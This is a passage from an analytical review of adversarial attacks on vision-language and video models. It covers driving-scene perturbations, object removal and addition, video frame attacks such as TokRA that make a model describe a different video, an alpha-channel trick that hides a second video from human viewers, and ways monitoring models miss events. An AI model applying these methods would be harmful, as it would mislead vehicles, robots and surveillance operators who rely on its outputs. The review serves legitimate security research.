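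To test the attack on similar scenes, Li and colleagues assembled Real Image Sequence Trajectories (RIST), a dataset of 1,010 pictures from 28 continuous videos. The pictures are grouped into categories, each a run of 10 similar frames that show one event, such as driving through an intersection or picking up a cup. Each of the 15 driving videos supplies five categories, and each of the 13 robot videos, filmed from the robot's wrist, supplies two. For each driving category, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as the driving system and pick the action most likely to endanger traffic, then used its choice as the false answer. They chose the robot's false answers in a similar way.

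In RIST, pictures from different categories of the same video had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 when measured with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts in one shared space. This similarity is closer to a measure of meaning than of pixel distance, and the theorem uses pixel distance. The annotators left out repetitive stretches, such as cars idling at stoplights, and filtered out highly similar pictures. RIST therefore probably contains few pairs like the one in the example, where only the light in front of a waiting car changes.

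On pictures not used in training, the attack succeeded in 72% of cases with two targets on the robot videos and 62% with five targets on the driving videos, compared with averages of 95% and 70% for the border on ImageNet. The success rate against InternVL3 on the driving videos was 61%, slightly below the average for the three models, so InternVL3 wasn't easier to attack than the other two on average, although it had been on ImageNet. Results also varied widely from video to video, which Li and colleagues attribute to differences in lighting and background, and to categories being more alike in some videos than in others.

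The attack on InternVL3 succeeded on 100% of the driving pictures used for training but on only 61% of the others. If the five categories had been too alike for the encoder to separate, no perturbation could have produced all five answers on the training pictures. So the limit in the theorem can't explain the drop.

Li and colleagues attribute the lower success rates on RIST to overfitting on a small training set, which seems right. They trained on half of each category, or five pictures, compared with 50 per category on ImageNet. (They say the training set has 50 pictures, but that is the size of a whole driving trajectory, so by their own split it should be 25.) When they trained a two-target border on ImageNet with only 10 pictures, it succeeded on 10% to 85% of test pictures, depending on the model, with an average of 53%. The robot result was higher, at 72%, even though it used no more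 training pictures than that. The lower rates on RIST therefore don't show that similar scenes are harder to exploit.

The comparison with ImageNet is not quite fair, though, because the RIST test pictures come from the same short runs as the training pictures. A border trained on five views of an intersection only had to work on five more views from the same drive. Li and colleagues didn't test whether it would still work the next day, in different traffic, or at another intersection. An attacker would need advance footage of the route that resembles what the camera later records.

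### Removing one truck from the description

An attacker who can alter each picture separately doesn't need one border that works across many scenes. *ADVEDM* describes such an attack, which makes faint changes to a single picture. One version makes the model overlook an object that is there, and the other makes it report an object that isn't. In both, the attacker tries to keep the rest of the model's description unchanged.

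To remove a truck, the attacker first uses the model's vision and text encoders to compare the embedding of every image patch with the text embedding of the word "truck", and marks the 20% of patches that match best. The attack then adjusts the pixels with three aims:

- The embedding of the whole picture should move away from the text embedding of "truck".
- The marked patches should have embeddings like those of the same patches blacked out.
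- The other patches should keep their original embeddings, weighted by how much attention the encoder pays to each.

Adding an object requires an example picture, because the encoder's text and picture embeddings are too far apart for a word alone to work. The researchers generated a picture of an object, such as a pedestrian, and chose a 100-by-100-pixel area of background in the dashcam picture. They then altered the dashcam picture until the encoder represented that area much as it represented the pedestrian and gave the area more attention.

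They first tested the attack on 1,000 everyday photographs and five general models. Removal worked in 76.8% of cases and addition in 70.2%. Three older attacks changed the target object slightly more often in most cases, at 74% to 85%. But their preservation rate, the share of objects in the original description that also appear in the new one, was only 11% to 19%, compared with 67% for removal and 72% for addition. This rate counts the removed object as a loss, so a perfect removal from a description of five objects would score only 80%. Even so, the attack often changed other parts of the description besides its target.

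The driving tests used 100 road scenes each from the Dolphins benchmark and the DriveLM-nuScenes dataset. An attack counted as a success only if the model returned a valid driving decision that matched the false scene.

| Model | Removal, Dolphins scenes | Addition, Dolphins scenes | Removal, DriveLM scenes | Addition, DriveLM scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v2 | 74% | 68% | 79% | 73% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78% | 73% | 83% | 79% |
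| Otter-Image | 62% | 66% | 75% | 71% |
| Dolphins | 84% | 79% | 86% | 82% |

The older attacks had average success rates between 14% and 20% on the same scenes. Dolphins, the model trained for driving, was the easiest to mislead in every column. On a robot arm's tasks, removal succeeded in 68.8% of cases and addition in 64.5%. Removal also worked in about 58% of cases on three commercial models whose encoders the attacker couldn't access, but the researchers had to allow changes twice as large.

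One scene shows why such a false description is hard to notice. Without an attack, the model described a green light, a truck ahead in its lane and cars in the left lane, and concluded that the vehicle should go straight on at a safe distance. Under an older attack, it described a plate of fruit and a cat, and declined to make any decision. After the removal attack, it described a green light and a clear lane ahead, and concluded that the vehicle could accelerate safely.

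A reader of the last answer would find a plausible street, a correct traffic light and a decision that follows from both. A program that checks whether the output is valid, on topic and consistent would also accept it. The error is an omission, so a reader can find it only by looking at the picture again or consulting another sensor. An added pedestrian is easier to check because the description mentions it, and a reader can look for it in the picture. *ADVEDM* reports how much of the description survives but doesn't test whether people or programs notice the change.

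The attack only controls whether an object is present. Moving an object or changing how two objects relate is left for future work. Many fine distinctions on the road depend on where objects are or how they relate, such as whether the car is in a cycle lane or a car lane.

### How well do models make these distinctions without an attack?

Models often get small road details wrong on unaltered pictures. *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) introduces FGTR-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about single traffic pictures. Each question has four options, and where possible the wrong ones come from things that could be confused with the answer in the same scene. In the validation set, the detail that decides the answer covers less than 0.1% of the picture in 71% of questions. In a picture of 336 by 336 pixels, that would be a square of about 10 by 10 pixels or less. Two of the models that Li and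 colleagues attacked, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, scored as follows on the test set of 4,947 questions:

| Type of question | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 41.9% | 86.7% |
| Traffic lights by day | 77.5% | 97.9% |
| Traffic lights at night | 29.3% | 77.7% |
| Small roadside hazards | 14.4% | 34.0% |
| Small or distant road users | 42.0% | 51.3% |
| All questions | 41.0% | 69.9% |

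Qwen2.5-VL is reliable on traffic lights by day, but on roadside hazards such as cones and debris it does not score much better than the 25% expected from guessing. LLaVA-1.5 scores below 25% on these hazards, so the wrong options must be misleading it. Training on nearly 35,000 questions of the same kind barely changed either model's score on these hazards.

Lanes are difficult too. In *RoadBench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on road markings. One task was to decide from a picture taken inside a car whether the car was on the main road or the service road beside it. The two answers were equally common, so guessing would give 50%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which Li and colleagues attacked, scored 51.5%, GPT-5 68.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.8%. Another task was to name the permitted directions for each lane. GPT-5, the best model without special training, got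 62.6% right, while a fixed rule based on common traffic layouts got 60.5% without using any picture. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

An attacker might be able to exploit the difference between a main road and a service road even if a model can't tell them apart, because the information may reach the language model without affecting its usual answers. *Beyond Scene Priors* attributes the errors to this, arguing that the models detect small details but fail to use them. Its remedy, which strengthens the visual tokens most relevant to the question, is weak evidence for that view because it raised the overall score by only 2.1 points over the same model with ordinary training, and the score on roadside hazards by one point. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. Training a small model on *RoadBench* examples raised its accuracy on the main-road question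 from 53.9% to 83.0%. The pictures evidently contain most of the information needed to answer, and an attacker with access to the gradients might be able to exploit information that the model doesn't use before this training.

Errors on unaltered pictures also make attack results hard to interpret. If a test counted every wrong answer as a success, a perturbation that did nothing would score 48.5% against Qwen2.5-VL on the main-road question. The word-for-word criterion in Li and colleagues' tests largely avoids this problem, since a model asked to describe a picture is unlikely to answer "accelerate" by accident. The problem affects *ADVEDM*'s removal results more, because a model that overlooks a distant truck without the attack can still give the expected false decision.

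The problem is greatest for Bin Jahlan and colleagues, whose criterion compares each description only with the model's own earlier one and doesn't measure how accurate either was. In their clip of the street with snow banks, the reference caption describes the car as waiting in traffic, so Dolphins' description already differed from it before the attack.

Researchers could deal with this by counting only the cases that a model gets right without an attack, and by repeating the test with random noise of the same strength, as Żołna and colleagues did for borders in 2018. That would leave few cases to test for the finest details. LLaVA-1.5 answered only about 115 of the 800 questions on roadside hazards correctly, fewer than the roughly 200 expected from guessing.

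## What happens when the video frames themselves are altered?

Faint changes to a clip's frames can make a video model answer questions wrongly, and in the strongest recent test they made a model describe a different video. The effect depends on which frames the model samples, because altered frames have no effect if they are skipped, and any unaltered frames in the sample still show what happened.

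Four attacks each solved a different problem. FMM-Attack misled video models whose parameters the attacker knew. I2V-MLLM misled models that the attacker couldn't inspect, CAVALRY-V made the computation fast enough for long videos, and TokRA let the attacker choose the false content. All four were tested on general web videos, while separate research covers attacks on driving clips.

### Altering the frames with the most movement

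Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FMM-Attack*, set out to alter only a small share of a clip's frames. Their program first estimates the optical flow, which is the movement of each point from one frame to the next. It then ranks the frames by their average flow and keeps the top few, because frames with a lot of movement differ most from their neighbours and tend to hold more of the information needed for the answer. For these frames it looks for the perturbation Δ that solves

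minimise λ₁ ‖M·Δ‖ − λ₂ ℓ_video − λ₃ ℓ_LLM

The mask M is 1 for the chosen frames and 0 for all others. The first term keeps the changes small. ℓ_video is the mean squared difference between the video features of the clean clip and those of the altered one, and ℓ_LLM is the same difference measured in the language model's last hidden layer, just before the model produces words. Both of these terms have a minus sign, so the search pushes the features away from their clean values. The attack is untargeted and white-box.

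The researchers tested Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat, two early video models, with a budget of 16 levels. The questions came from ActivityNet-200, a collection of videos of human activities, and MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short clips. GPT-3.5 graded each answer from 1 to 5 against the correct one. These are Video-ChatGPT's average grades on ActivityNet-200:

| What the model received | Average grade |
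|---|---|
| Unaltered clip | 3.20 |
| Random noise on every frame | 3.10 |
| FMM-Attack on 20% of frames | 2.75 |
| FMM-Attack on 40% of frames | 2.62 |
| Entirely black clip | 2.50 |
| FMM-Attack on 60% of frames | 2.22 |
| FMM-Attack on 80% of frames | 2.00 |
| FMM-Attack on every frame | 1.64 |

On the black clip, which serves as a control, Video-ChatGPT still scored 2.50, so it must have guessed many answers from the question alone. Altering 20% of the frames lowered the score less than blacking out the whole clip, but altering every frame lowered it more, because false visual information can override a good guess.

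The abstract of *FMM-Attack* emphasises perturbing a small fraction of frames, but its main results come from clips in which every frame was altered. Choosing frames by optical flow also made little difference to the grades. With 20% of frames altered, the grade was 2.75 when they were chosen by flow, 2.78 when they were chosen at random, and 2.76 when they formed a continuous run. The flow method did somewhat better on a measure of how close the answers were to the correct ones in CLIP's representation. The tests were imprecise, though. On VideoChat, random noise raised accuracy on ActivityNet-200 from 35% to 47%, and there is no reason to expect noise to improve a model's answers.

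Successful attacks often produced garbled output, such as a long string of sixes. Such output disables a monitoring system, but anyone who reads it will know something is wrong.

### How many altered frames does the model receive?

FMM-Attack chooses which frames to alter by movement, while most video models sample frames by their position in the clip, so a model may miss some of the altered frames. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*. They ran FMM-Attack with white-box access against Video-LLaMA, which samples at most 8 frames per video, and counted how many of the sampled frames had been altered.

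| Share of frames altered | Altered frames among the 8 sampled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 23.1% |
| 30% | 2.67 | 28.5% |
| 50% | 4.02 | 34.3% |
| 70% | 5.87 | 41.0% |
| 90% | 7.36 | 58.4% |
| 100% | 8.00 | 64.1% |

The middle column is close to what choosing frames at random would give, so choosing them by movement barely helps an attacker reach the sampled frames. Between 1.35 and 5.87 altered frames, the success rate rose by about 4 percentage points per extra frame, but between 5.87 and 8 it rose by about 11. Apparently, one or two clean frames among the eight were often enough for Video-LLaMA to answer correctly.

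The lowest success rates in the table are weaker evidence of damage than they appear. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model wrongly answers a question it had answered correctly before the attack. FMM perturbations made for VideoChat had a 20.7% success rate against Video-LLaMA, yet the model's overall accuracy was 54.1%, slightly above its 53.8% on clean videos, because about as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong. A success rate of about 21% on this model can therefore mean no net loss of accuracy, and the 23.1% in the first row is only slightly higher.

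An attacker who knows the sampling rule can alter only the frames that the model will receive. Otherwise, the safest option is to alter every frame, because sampling methods vary between models. Some take frames at even intervals, while others select them at scene changes or by a learned measure of importance.

### Attacking video models through an image model

Huang and colleagues also tested a plain white-box attack that alters exactly the frames a model samples. It succeeded on 52% to 69% of questions against the model it was made for, but on only 5% to 25% against another model given the same videos. They concluded that such a perturbation fits how one particular model combines frames. Their own attack, I2V-MLLM, uses a surrogate model that handles only still images.

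The attacker divides the video into short segments and takes the first frame of each as a key frame, so that 30% of all frames are key frames. The image model, for example BLIP-2, processes them, and the attacker adjusts their pixels with three aims:

- The frames' embeddings, averaged once over time and once over the area of each frame, should stop resembling those of the clean frames.
- The features should also differ from the clean ones after the projector, the layer that connects the vision encoder to the language model.
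- Those features should no longer match a sentence that states the correct answer, such as "The man is eating".

The third aim assumes that the attacker knows the questions and their answers, but this knowledge adds little. In one comparison, the average success rate was 49.4% with such sentences and 48.3% with the questions alone.

Finally, the attacker copies each key frame's perturbation onto the frames that follow it, up to the next key frame. This solves the sampling problem, because every frame the target might pick is now altered. Neighbouring frames look very alike, so the copied perturbation still works on them. Copying raised the average success rate from 32.7% to 58.0%. A more elaborate version, which moved the perturbation along with the objects in the video, reached only 42.7%, perhaps because moving it distorts the pattern.

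The researchers tested four video models on MSVD-QA, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. They used BLIP-2 as a surrogate to craft the changes, with no access to the target models.

| Model | Accuracy on clean videos | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9% | 34.7% | 48.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0% | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| VideoChat | 60.2% | 26.1% | 63.1% |
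| Video-LLaMA | 53.8% | 17.1% | 74.9% |

Here accuracy falls as the attack success rate rises, so the attack does real damage. On a second set of questions, MSRVTT-QA, the results table gives an average success rate of 60.8%, but the abstract of the version Huang and colleagues published at the 2026 AAAI conference gives 58.3%.

Some of this transfer may come from shared components. BLIP-2 and VideoChat both connect their encoder to their language model through a module called a Q-Former. When Huang and colleagues used surrogates with a simple linear layer instead, the attack's success rate against VideoChat dropped from 63% to about 50%, while its success rate against LLaVA-NeXT-Video hardly changed. An attacker who correctly guesses the target's architecture would therefore do better, but the attack can still work if the guess is wrong.

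The same altered videos also worsened the models' free-form descriptions, even though the attacker had made the perturbations for question answering. Such descriptions are closer to a monitoring system's output than answers to short questions are. GPT-4o-mini graded the descriptions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the four models scored between 52 and 62 on clean videos and between 4 and 38 on altered ones.

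The changes have to be fairly strong to work. When changes were limited to 2 levels, the average success rate was 18%, which ordinary variation in a model's answers could explain. The rate rose to 41% with a limit of 8 levels and 70% with a limit of 32.

### A generator for long videos

All the attacks described so far run a separate search for each video, which takes a lot of computation when a video has thousands of frames. In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, a generator, that outputs a perturbation for each frame in one pass. Most of the computation happens during training, so the trained generator can alter a video several minutes long within seconds. It alters every frame, so the attacker doesn't need to know which frames the model samples.

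In training, the generator learns to increase

λ₁ L_sem + λ₂ L_vis + λ₃ L_aux

The first term, L_sem, grows as the surrogate model assigns less probability to the words of the correct answer. L_vis is the squared distance between the surrogate's visual features for the clean frames and for the altered ones. L_aux is the same distance between the features of a separate image classifier trained to resist attacks. Such a classifier responds more smoothly to changes in the pixels, and Zhang and colleagues expected this to help the perturbation transfer. The surrogate was the smallest version of InternVL-2.5, with a billion parameters.

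The generator trained first on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, then on questions about images, and finally on groups of frames from the same video. That last stage made its perturbations follow the video's movement more closely than those of older attacks that produce a new pattern for each frame.

The tests used a budget of 16 levels and MMBench-Video, a benchmark with videos from 30 seconds to 6 minutes long. Zhang and colleagues report that CAVALRY-V improved on older attacks by an average of 22.8%. This is a relative gain, not a success rate. Across seven models, CAVALRY-V lowered the benchmark scores by a total of 1.13 points, while the best older attack on each model lowered them by a total of 0.92 points, and the first total is 22.8% larger.

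The effect on the models was modest, with the seven losing about 10% of their clean scores on average. Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 1.45 to 1.25, Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 1.59 to 1.39, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 1.88 to 1.70. I2V-MLLM did far more damage with the same budget, but it was tested on older models with questions about short clips. It is unclear from these two results whether newer models resist transferred attacks better or this benchmark is less sensitive to them.

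X-Transfer, one of the older attacks in the comparison, applies a single universal perturbation to every frame of every video. It achieved almost four fifths of CAVALRY-V's total effect with no computation per video. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the two were practically equal, at 1.71 and 1.70.

In one example, a model under attack mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat but still correctly explained what a non-Newtonian fluid is, because it didn't need the video for that. Questions about what a camera recorded are at risk because, like the question about the car, their answers depend on the video.

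### Replacing one video with another

The attacks above are untargeted. *FMM-Attack* describes a targeted version but shows only one example. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) tests targeted replacement on a larger scale. Its attack, TokRA (token-level representation alignment), starts with a source video, which the attacker alters, and a target video, which the attacker wants the model to describe instead.

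The main model tested was Qwen3-VL, whose parameters are public. It groups sampled frames into pairs and divides each pair into a grid of blocks. Each block produces one visual token in each of four sequences, or streams. One stream enters the language model at its input, and the other three join in its early layers. The language model receives nothing else from the video. Token number i always comes from the same place in the frame, whatever the frame shows. If the source and target videos have the same size and length, every source token therefore has a counterpart in the target.

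TokRA makes each source token resemble its counterpart. The loss is

L = − average over all streams s and positions i of cos( f_s⁽ⁱ⁾(x + δ), f_s⁽ⁱ⁾(x_target) )

where f_s⁽ⁱ⁾ is token i in stream s, x is the source and x_target is the target. If every token pointed in the same direction as its counterpart, L would reach −1. No question appears in the formula, so the attacker doesn't have to know what someone will ask. To stay within the budget, the program writes the perturbation as ε·tanh(δ_raw) and adjusts δ_raw for 500 steps. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no value can change by more than ε.

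### A strict test of replacement

A description that mentions the target may also mention the source, so Zhang and colleagues asked separate questions about each altered video, starting a new conversation for each question. A replacement counted as complete only if the model's answers were all intelligible, named the target as the main object or activity, stated that the video contained the target, and stated that it didn't contain the source. A fourth task, a one-sentence description, didn't count towards this criterion because a description can treat different things as the main subject.

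The researchers combined five-second clips from MSVD into 128 source-target pairs, some closely related in meaning and others with little in common. Qwen3-VL labeled the main subject of each clean clip, so the source labels match the model's output without an attack.

With ε = 1/255, each colour value can only stay the same or move by one brightness level. This was enough for complete replacement in 35.9% of the pairs, or 46 of 128. In 70.3%, the model said that the video contained the target. With ε = 2/255, these figures rose to 63.3% and 90.6%. The table compares TokRA with two other attacks at this second budget:

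| Result on video at ε = 2/255 | TokRA | Attack on the output | Adapted PA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the target | 75.8% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Describes the target as the main subject | 76.6% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| Confirms the target | 90.6% | 60.2% | 18.0% |
| Denies the source | 78.1% | 28.9% | 7.0% |
| Complete replacement | 63.3% | 6.3% | 0% |

The attack on the output adjusts the pixels until the model is likely to answer one particular question with the target's name. The model then often confirms the target but usually still reports the source. Zhang and colleagues adapted PA-Attack, an untargeted attack on the vision encoder, to aim at a target. When they raised its budget to 16/255, the model denied the source in 74% of the pairs but named the target in only 4%. Removing the true scene and installing a false one are separate tasks, and TokRA does both because moving a token towards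 the target also moves it away from the source.

The rates at which the model confirmed the target probably overstate the attacks' effect. At ε = 1/255, PA-Attack made the model name the target in fewer than 2% of pairs, yet the model confirmed the target in 16.4%. An attack that weak probably changed little, so in some pairs the source clip may contain something that fits the target's label. A similar share of TokRA's 70.3% could have the same cause. Complete replacement is much less likely to happen by chance, because the model must also name the target and deny its earlier label for the source.

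GPT-5.6 Sol judged all the answers, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones. Two of the criterion's three questions are yes-or-no, which leaves little room for error. The third, naming the target, is more open to interpretation because the judge has to decide which synonyms count. The sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. With 128 pairs, the 35.9% figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and some pairs share a video.

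### Video needed smaller changes than still images

On still images, TokRA needed about four times the budget for a similar result. On 469 pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, complete replacement almost never succeeded at 1/255, but it succeeded in 8.7% of cases at 2/255 and 38.2% at 4/255.

This does not show that video is inherently easier to attack, because the images and clips came from different datasets with different subjects. The questions also differed slightly, since a video could count as an object or an activity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets may explain some of the gap.

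They also checked whether the larger number of visual tokens in a video makes the attack easier. At each of four sampling rates from 0.5 to 4 frames per second, they made and tested a new set of altered videos. The number of visual tokens rose from 896 to 4,480, but complete replacement at ε = 2/255 stayed between 55% and 63%, so the number of tokens doesn't explain the gap. Small differences between rates mean little, because the two lowest rates differed by 2 points even though they selected the same frames.

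The pairing of frames might explain the difference between video and still images. In a video, each token draws on two different frames, which the attacker can alter independently. A still image fills both places in the pair, so the attacker would have only half as many separate pixel values to alter per token. Nobody has tested this explanation.

On images at 4/255, TokRA achieved complete replacement 38.2% of the time when it aligned all four streams, and 50.1% when it aligned only the three that join the language model's early layers. The headline figures therefore understate how easily an attacker with full access could replace a scene in Qwen3-VL.

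### What TokRA assumes about the video system

TokRA alters only the frames that the model will sample. A five-second clip has 150 frames, and at 2 frames per second the model samples 10 of them. At 4 frames per second it would sample 20 evenly spaced frames, and only the first and last would be altered.

A lower sampling rate could cause a different problem for the attacker. At 1 frame per second, the model takes frames 0, 50, 99 and 149, all of which the attacker has altered. But it would pair frame 0 with frame 50, and the attacker computed the changes to frame 0 together with those to a frame around number 17. Zhang and colleagues state that the sampling rate must be the same, but they didn't measure how much of the effect remains when the rates differ. Copying the perturbation to neighbouring frames, as in I2V-MLLM, might help the attacker, but nobody has tried it with changes this small.

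The attack is white-box, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it transfers to other models. A similar attack on images worked on Qwen2.5-VL, with complete replacement in 33.0% of cases at a perturbation limit of 4/255, but on LLaVA-1.5 the search did not converge within 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues saved the altered frames losslessly and fed them directly to the model, so the result doesn't show that a change of one brightness level would survive video compression.

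The attacker needs the source frames before starting the search, which takes 500 steps for each pair of frames. The attack therefore suits stored footage better than a live feed, provided the attacker can find out which public model will process the footage and how that model samples frames.

### Semantic fusion

In one test, the source was a scene from a film and the target showed someone peeling potatoes. With changes of one brightness level, Qwen3-VL described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but it placed the action outdoors and included the woman and the watermark from the film. Asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which appears in neither video. In another test, the model described an altered clip of a cat as a cooking scene in which someone poured a creamy substance into a bowl. The description still included a bottle with a red cap and patterned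 tiles from the cat video in the background.

Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion, where one description combines content from the source and the target. In their video examples, the action mostly came from the target and the setting from the source. Fusion can also occur when the replacement counts as complete. For example, the model described a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps as a tabby cat on the same steps, and denied that there was a dog.

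They explain fusion as the language model rationalising contradictory visual signals. That may claim too much, because a cat on stone steps contains no contradiction. A simpler explanation is that some visual tokens come close to the target while others keep most of the source, and the language model describes the mixture as it would any other scene. The examples don't show whether the model registers a conflict.

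Zhang and colleagues give examples of fusion but don't count cases, so its frequency is unknown. They did count partial replacements, in which the model confirms the target but either fails to name it or doesn't deny the source. On images at 4/255, these made up 42.4% of TokRA's results, more than the complete replacements. On video, about a quarter of the pairs remained partial replacements even with larger budgets. The potato video is one of them, so it counts as a failure under the strict criterion even though the description is false.

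A description that mixes real and false details is harder for a reviewer to catch than FMM-Attack's strings of sixes. A reviewer who knows the location would recognise the background and might trust the rest. *ADVEDM*'s attacker has to add terms to the loss to keep the surroundings intact, while in TokRA parts of them survive even though the loss aims to replace everything. However, TokRA's attacker can't choose which parts survive, and an answer like "banana" could still reveal the alteration.

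## What can a monitoring model miss when it sees only some of the frames?

A monitoring model can miss an entire event if none of the frames it receives show the event. It can also receive frames that show the event and still not report it. A surveillance operator who reads the model's summaries instead of watching the screens cannot tell these two failures apart. If the summary leaves out a theft, the operator has no reason to open the recording. Both failures can happen without anyone tampering with the footage.

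### The gap between samples

A two-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames. If the software takes 16 of them at even intervals, they lie about 8 seconds apart. Suppose an event lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment, while the samples are s seconds apart. The chance that the whole event falls between two samples is roughly

1 − d/s if d is less than s, and 0 otherwise.

A two-second event, such as a shove or a bag snatching, would have a 1 − 2/8, or 75%, chance of falling entirely between sampled frames. The chance would be 50% for a four-second event and zero for one lasting eight seconds or more.

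At one sample per second, about two frames would show a two-second event, but a half-second event would still go missing half the time. This is a common setting. *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes Google's documentation for its Gemini models, which gives a rate of one frame per second and warns that details of fast action may be lost. The documentation also gives a cost of 258 tokens per frame, which allows a comparison for the two-minute clip:

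| Sampling | Frames | Chance of missing a 2-second event | Chance of missing a half-second event | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 frames per clip | 16 | 75% | 94% | 4,128 |
| 1 frame per second | 120 | 0% | 50% | 30,960 |
| 2 frames per second | 240 | 0% | 0% | 61,920 |
| Every frame | 3,600 | 0% | 0% | 928,800 |

Reading every frame of a two-minute video from one camera would use almost a million tokens. Even at one sampled frame per second, a full day of video comes to 86,400 frames, or about 22 million tokens.

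An operator can lower this cost by using fewer tokens per frame. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists a default of 70 for some models, and Fora Soft, a software company, reports 66 for Gemini's low-resolution setting. At 70 tokens per frame, a day of video uses about 6 million tokens, but the model gets less detail from each frame. An operator can also examine only selected stretches more closely. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes a Gemini mode that resamples such stretches at a higher rate and lists anomaly detection among its uses. If a coarse first pass selects those stretches, though, it can miss an event that needed a closer look.

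### Events in plain view

In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open video models notice violence, crime or pornography that a human viewer would clearly see. They added such footage to 200 ordinary videos in three forms: a four-second full-screen segment, a small inset in one corner throughout the video, and a see-through layer over the whole picture. They then asked each model whether the video contained the type of content they had added, and counted every "no" as an omission.

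They blame three design flaws:

- The software samples so few frames that it can skip a short segment.
- To save space, it merges the visual tokens within each frame. Reducing a grid of 14 by 14 tokens to 7 by 7, for example, keeps only a quarter of them and blurs small details.
- The language model gives too little weight to the visual tokens compared with the text.

These are the omission rates, averaged over the three kinds of content:

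| Model | Four-second segment | Corner inset | See-through layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video, 7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Sampling can't explain the results in the last two columns, because the inset and the layer were present in every frame. It probably doesn't fully explain the first column either. With 16 samples from a two-minute video, a four-second segment would fall between samples only about half the time, but the models missed it well over 90% of the time. The appendix to Cao and colleagues' paper lists LLaVA-Video as sampling one frame per second. If the test used that rate, the model received about four frames of each segment and still answered "no" 95% of the time.

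The evidence for the third flaw comes from comparing LLaVA-Video with its own vision encoder. Cao and colleagues used a probe to read the answer directly from the encoder's output, and the probe recognised clearly more of the harmful videos than the full model did. The encoder had captured information that the model later lost. But token merging also happens after the encoder, so the loss could be due to the second flaw rather than the third.

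A model that answered "no" to every question would have an omission rate of 100%, so interpreting the rates requires checking that the model can recognise such content. LLaVA-Video passes this check because its omission rate fell below 20% for all three kinds of content when the inset took up half the picture's width and half its height. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video were given insets of at most 30% of the picture's width and height and hardly responded to any of them, so their rates may partly reflect a general tendency to answer "no".

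Cao and colleagues asked directly about the harmful content, while an operator's routine summary may come from a prompt that doesn't mention it. Such summaries would presumably leave out even more, but the omission rates don't measure this. The tests also didn't include commercial models.

Even a correct "yes" may not help the operator find the event. Cao and colleagues asked the model for each event's time, its place in the picture and a short description. They printed nine examples in which the model had detected something, and it gave the wrong time range in all nine. In one, a theft took place 51 seconds into a video lasting 1 minute 52 seconds, but the model put it at 59 minutes and described a woman speaking in a hospital. An operator who looked for that scene might dismiss a correct alarm as false.

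The gaps between sampled frames are much longer in long recordings. Cao and colleagues describe 32 frames as typical for hour-long videos, which puts the samples almost two minutes apart. By the same arithmetic, a 30-second assault would fall between samples about 73% of the time.

### Omission without crafted pixels

These tests added ordinary video that was not designed using a model's gradients, so an accident or a theft can go unreported in the same way without an attacker. Manipulation requires crafted pixels, like the altered frames that made Qwen3-VL describe a different video.

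A truck can be missing from a model's summary because no sampled frame showed it or because crafted pixels hid it from the model. These causes call for different responses. Denser sampling makes the model less likely to miss a short event, but it offers no protection if an attacker has altered every frame.

### One file, two pictures

An operator who doubts a summary can check it against the recording only if the operator and the model see the same picture. Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can You Trust What You See?* that one video file can present a different picture to each.

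Some video formats store a transparency value, called the alpha channel, alongside the three colour values of each pixel. A video player uses it to mix the stored colours with a background, which is usually black. Most vision models accept only the three colour values, so their software discards the transparency and passes on the unmixed colours. The model can therefore receive a different scene from the one the player shows for the same file.

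Yi and colleagues tested this on five object detectors, programs that mark objects in a picture, using street scenes filmed from a car. For every test video, the detections matched the hidden video better than the one a person would see. The average overlap score was 44% with the hidden video and 8% with the visible one.

They also made 6,660 combined videos for Open-VCLIP, a model that matches clips to text labels. The model ranked the hidden video's label first in 71.6% of cases and the visible video's label first in only 0.06%. The paper's text gives the first figure as over 90%, but its table shows that this is how often the hidden label was among the top five. The paper's claim of 100% success in all scenarios is therefore too strong. The evidence for Gemini 2.0 Flash is three examples in which the model described the hidden scene.

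Someone who watches the file before passing it to the model sees normal footage. The hidden video that the model receives is also ordinary footage, so it contains no suspicious noise. A reviewer who compares the model's summary with the recording would notice that they disagree, but would probably blame the model rather than the file. To find the cause, the reviewer would have to look at the video that the software gave the model.

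The method works only in greyscale, and the common MP4 format can't store transparency. These limits make it a more plausible threat to a system that accepts uploaded files than to a colour camera's live feed. The video player also affects what a person sees, since some players use a grey or white background. Yi and colleagues measured what the models detected but don't report testing whether human viewers noticed anything odd.

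### Tests on surveillance footage

Models miss many incidents in surveillance video even without an attacker. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite one- to three-second clips from two surveillance collections, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. They asked the model whether each clip showed anomalous human behaviour, such as fighting or theft.

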